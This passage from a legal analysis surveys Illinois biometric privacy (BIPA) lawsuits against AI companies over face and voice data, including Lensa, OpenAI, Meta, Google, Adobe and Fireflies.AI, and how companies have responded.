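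In August 2023, Judge Charles Breyer sent the dispute to arbitration under Lensa's terms of use. He rejected the users' argument that the arbitration clause was unfair, and never ruled on the merits of their privacy claims. Arbitration is private, so an arbitrator's view of face geometry would give later courts no guidance. The fallback arbitration clause in xAI's October terms could send a Grok user's claims to arbitration too.

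Wombo, a Canadian app that animates selfies so the faces appear to sing, also faced a BIPA suit. The outcome is unclear, but the court appears not to have ruled on whether the app scans faces. The 2022 case over another Canadian company's cartoon portraits ended on jurisdictional grounds, so the court did not rule on face scanning there either.

### Faces used to train AI models

Some plaintiffs object to how companies collected the data used to train their products. On 28 June 2023, sixteen people suing under their initials brought *P.M. v. OpenAI* in the federal court in San Francisco. They accused OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of taking personal data from across the internet to train products such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. One of their many claims, made under BIPA on behalf of Illinois residents, concerned facial data from pictures that OpenAI had allegedly collected.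 They withdrew the suit that September, before the court had ruled on any of the claims.

Illinois residents sued in 2020 over Diversity in Faces, IBM's collection of research photos, and the rulings went against them. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that Google won at summary judgment, as Amazon and Microsoft had, while the cases against IBM and the face recognition company FaceFirst ended by agreement. Unlike Grok's users, those plaintiffs did not claim any direct contact with the companies.

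#### The 2026 claims against Meta

Meta faces a training claim more obviously connected to face recognition. Kimery (2026), in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, reported on 7 September that a lawsuit accused the company of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for a face recognition system for its smart glasses. Four days later, The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* described a suit by two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, over unreleased face recognition software for the glasses. The two reports may concern the same case.

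If Meta did build such a system, the plaintiffs should find it fairly easy to argue that the data could identify people, since that would be the system's purpose. They may find it harder to show whose photos Meta used. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that in November, Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI models. Meta argued that the plaintiffs could not show it had used their specific photos. The motion may be part of the September dispute or a separate one.

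A Grok user who complains about an edit can avoid this argument, because he knows which photo he uploaded and when. He would face it if he claimed that xAI had also trained its models on his selfie.

Meta also argued that BIPA does not apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, along with their affiliates. Federal judges in Illinois have applied the exemption to universities because they handle student loans.

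If a court accepted Meta's version, many large technology companies could escape a biometric privacy law because they own a payments business, even one that has nothing to do with the biometrics. The effect would extend far beyond disputes over training data. A judge might hesitate to read the exemption so broadly, but the word "affiliate" gives Meta a serious textual argument. xAI could try a similar argument, because the group that owns it also owns X, which has a payments subsidiary. Nothing suggests that xAI has done so.

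### Voices

The largest recent group of BIPA cases against AI companies is about voices. On 11 May 2026, seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the broadcaster Carol Marin, sued Google and its parent company in federal court in northern Illinois (*Marin v. Alphabet*). They allege that Google extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of recorded speech to build its voice models, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Google allegedly used the models in products such as Gemini Live and YouTube's automatic dubbing.

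The theory has some technical basis. In 2018, Google researchers described a speech generator that could imitate a particular speaker using an embedding from a network trained to tell speakers apart. That embedding is the audio equivalent of a face template. But the experiment does not show that Google built its current products the same way.

MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked in late July for the dismissal of similar suits from the same group. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), both companies said that the complaints contain no facts showing that any plaintiff's voice was used in training. Google added that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing it extracts voiceprints. Judge April Perry has the Google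 case and Judge Steven Seeger has Meta's. Neither appears to have ruled on the motions.

Harjani may have to consider a related argument in *Kogon v. Google*, a suit by musicians, before he decides anything about Adams. Google (2026) argued in June that it had not extracted voiceprints and that its data could not identify the plaintiffs. His ruling there could show how much technical detail he expects in a complaint about generative AI, though Google may defend Gemini's photo editing differently.

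A suit against the software company Adobe, dating from 14 May 2026, is closer to the Grok claim. It concerns a tool that translates a recording into new audio in the same voice. The plaintiffs argue in Loevy's *Dorcus v Adobe Complaint* (2026) that processing a voice during translation "is itself the collection of a voiceprint", whether or not Adobe also trained its models on recordings. Wilson and Padilla likewise object to what happens when someone uses the product. The Adobe plaintiffs call every session a separate act of collection, but the 2024 amendment would usually limit each person to one recovery under the consent rule.

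#### The Fireflies.AI suits

Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies.AI in the federal court for central Illinois on 18 December 2025, alleging that its meeting assistant stores speakers' voiceprints (*Fireflies.ai Complaint*, 2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists three more suits against the company, two before Judge Seeger in northern Illinois and one in northern California. No court appears to have ruled in any of the four suits on whether the assistant makes voiceprints.

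The plaintiffs suing Fireflies.AI can infer more from the product than Grok's users can. Software has to tell voices apart to attribute each remark in a transcript to the right person, whereas Grok can edit a selfie without comparing the user with anyone else. Fireflies.AI could still argue that telling speakers apart during a single call is different from being able to identify them. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if the assistant recognised the same person at the next meeting.

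None of these newer voice cases has come close to the stage that *Delgado v. Meta* reached, where Judge Illston had evidence about what the company's systems could do.

### Why the suits have multiplied

Paul Hastings' *Double Trouble* describes an early wave of BIPA suits over employers' fingerprint clocks, a later one over consumer face scanning such as virtual make-up, and a current one over AI. AI assistants and image editors have made it normal for people to send companies their faces or voices, so the number of possible plaintiffs has grown quickly.

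Plaintiffs can also reuse a complaint with little extra work. The *Marin* plaintiffs filed suits against Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies within days of each other, using the same basic theory about training on voices. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) notes that, in addition to the BIPA claim, they accused Google of breaching Illinois laws on consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The case against Google could therefore continue even if the biometric claim failed.

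Past settlements make a company an attractive target for new suits. Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) lists several Google settlements, including one for $8.75 million in October 2025 over voice and face models that Google allegedly built from Illinois schoolchildren's use of its education software. The plaintiffs present this history as evidence that Google knew about the law. The settlements don't prove the new allegations, because a company can settle a weak claim to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

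Arbitration clauses don't always remove that pressure. Thousands of individual demands, as in Samsung's case, can produce large fees whatever the merits of the claims, according to the National Law Review.

### What companies have changed

Some companies have asked for consent. Google promised an opt-in for face grouping in Google Photos, and its newer voice-cloning tool, Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice, requires a recording in which the speaker agrees to the copying. The *Marin* plaintiffs cite this tool and another, Custom Voice, to argue that Google could have complied with the law when it trained its other models. But asking one customer to record a sentence is much easier than finding everyone whose voice appears in thousands of hours of audio.

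Other companies have kept features out of Illinois. In 2018 Google did not offer Illinois users its popular tool for matching a selfie with a painting. Amazon also left out Illinois in 2025 when it introduced a feature in the United States that lets Ring doorbells recognise familiar visitors.

In 2022 Meta switched off face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas. It insisted that the technology was not face recognition and said it wanted to avoid meritless litigation. Users lost the features whether or not Meta was right about the technology. The decision shows that the law can affect a product even when its maker denies scanning anyone, and that a company can withdraw a feature without admitting wrongdoing.

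No similar change to photo editing in Gemini or Grok is known, either a consent screen for face scans or a block for Illinois users. xAI did restrict Grok's edits of real people in January 2026, in response to the uproar over sexualised images rather than to BIPA, and said it would block some edits only where they were illegal. This suggests that xAI could treat Illinois users differently, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that asking them for a release would not be very difficult.

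### What the number of filings shows

Cities 92.9 refers to thousands of BIPA class actions, but most have little to do with AI. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), a study from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88% of the suits were disputes between employers and employees over biometric timekeeping. The study predates most of the AI cases. A worker who presses a finger to a time clock has a much simpler claim than someone who must prove what a neural network computed from a photo.

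Even a count limited to AI products can mislead, because most of the cases share plaintiffs or a defendant. Of the 12 cases on the map by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, an overlapping group of musicians brought four, the journalists and narrators brought three, and three concern Fireflies.AI. Of the other two, one concerns Microsoft's meeting software, and the other, *Adams v. Google*, is the only case on the map about a face.

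The cases that have ended also provide little evidence about the merits of the underlying claim. The Lensa users could not proceed in court because of a contract, and the plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI* chose to withdraw. Both cases could be counted as defeats for the plaintiffs, but neither judge decided whether the company had collected biometric data.

Suits with the same plaintiffs and nearly the same allegations can also end differently. In July 2026 Apple asked Judge Perry to bring the journalists' and narrators' nine cases before one judge. She refused because the companies have different lawyers who will probably raise different arguments, according to *Apple Fails to Get All AI Voice Training Suits Under Same Judge* (2026). One company might show that it trained only on licensed recordings, while another might have to explain why it made voiceprints.
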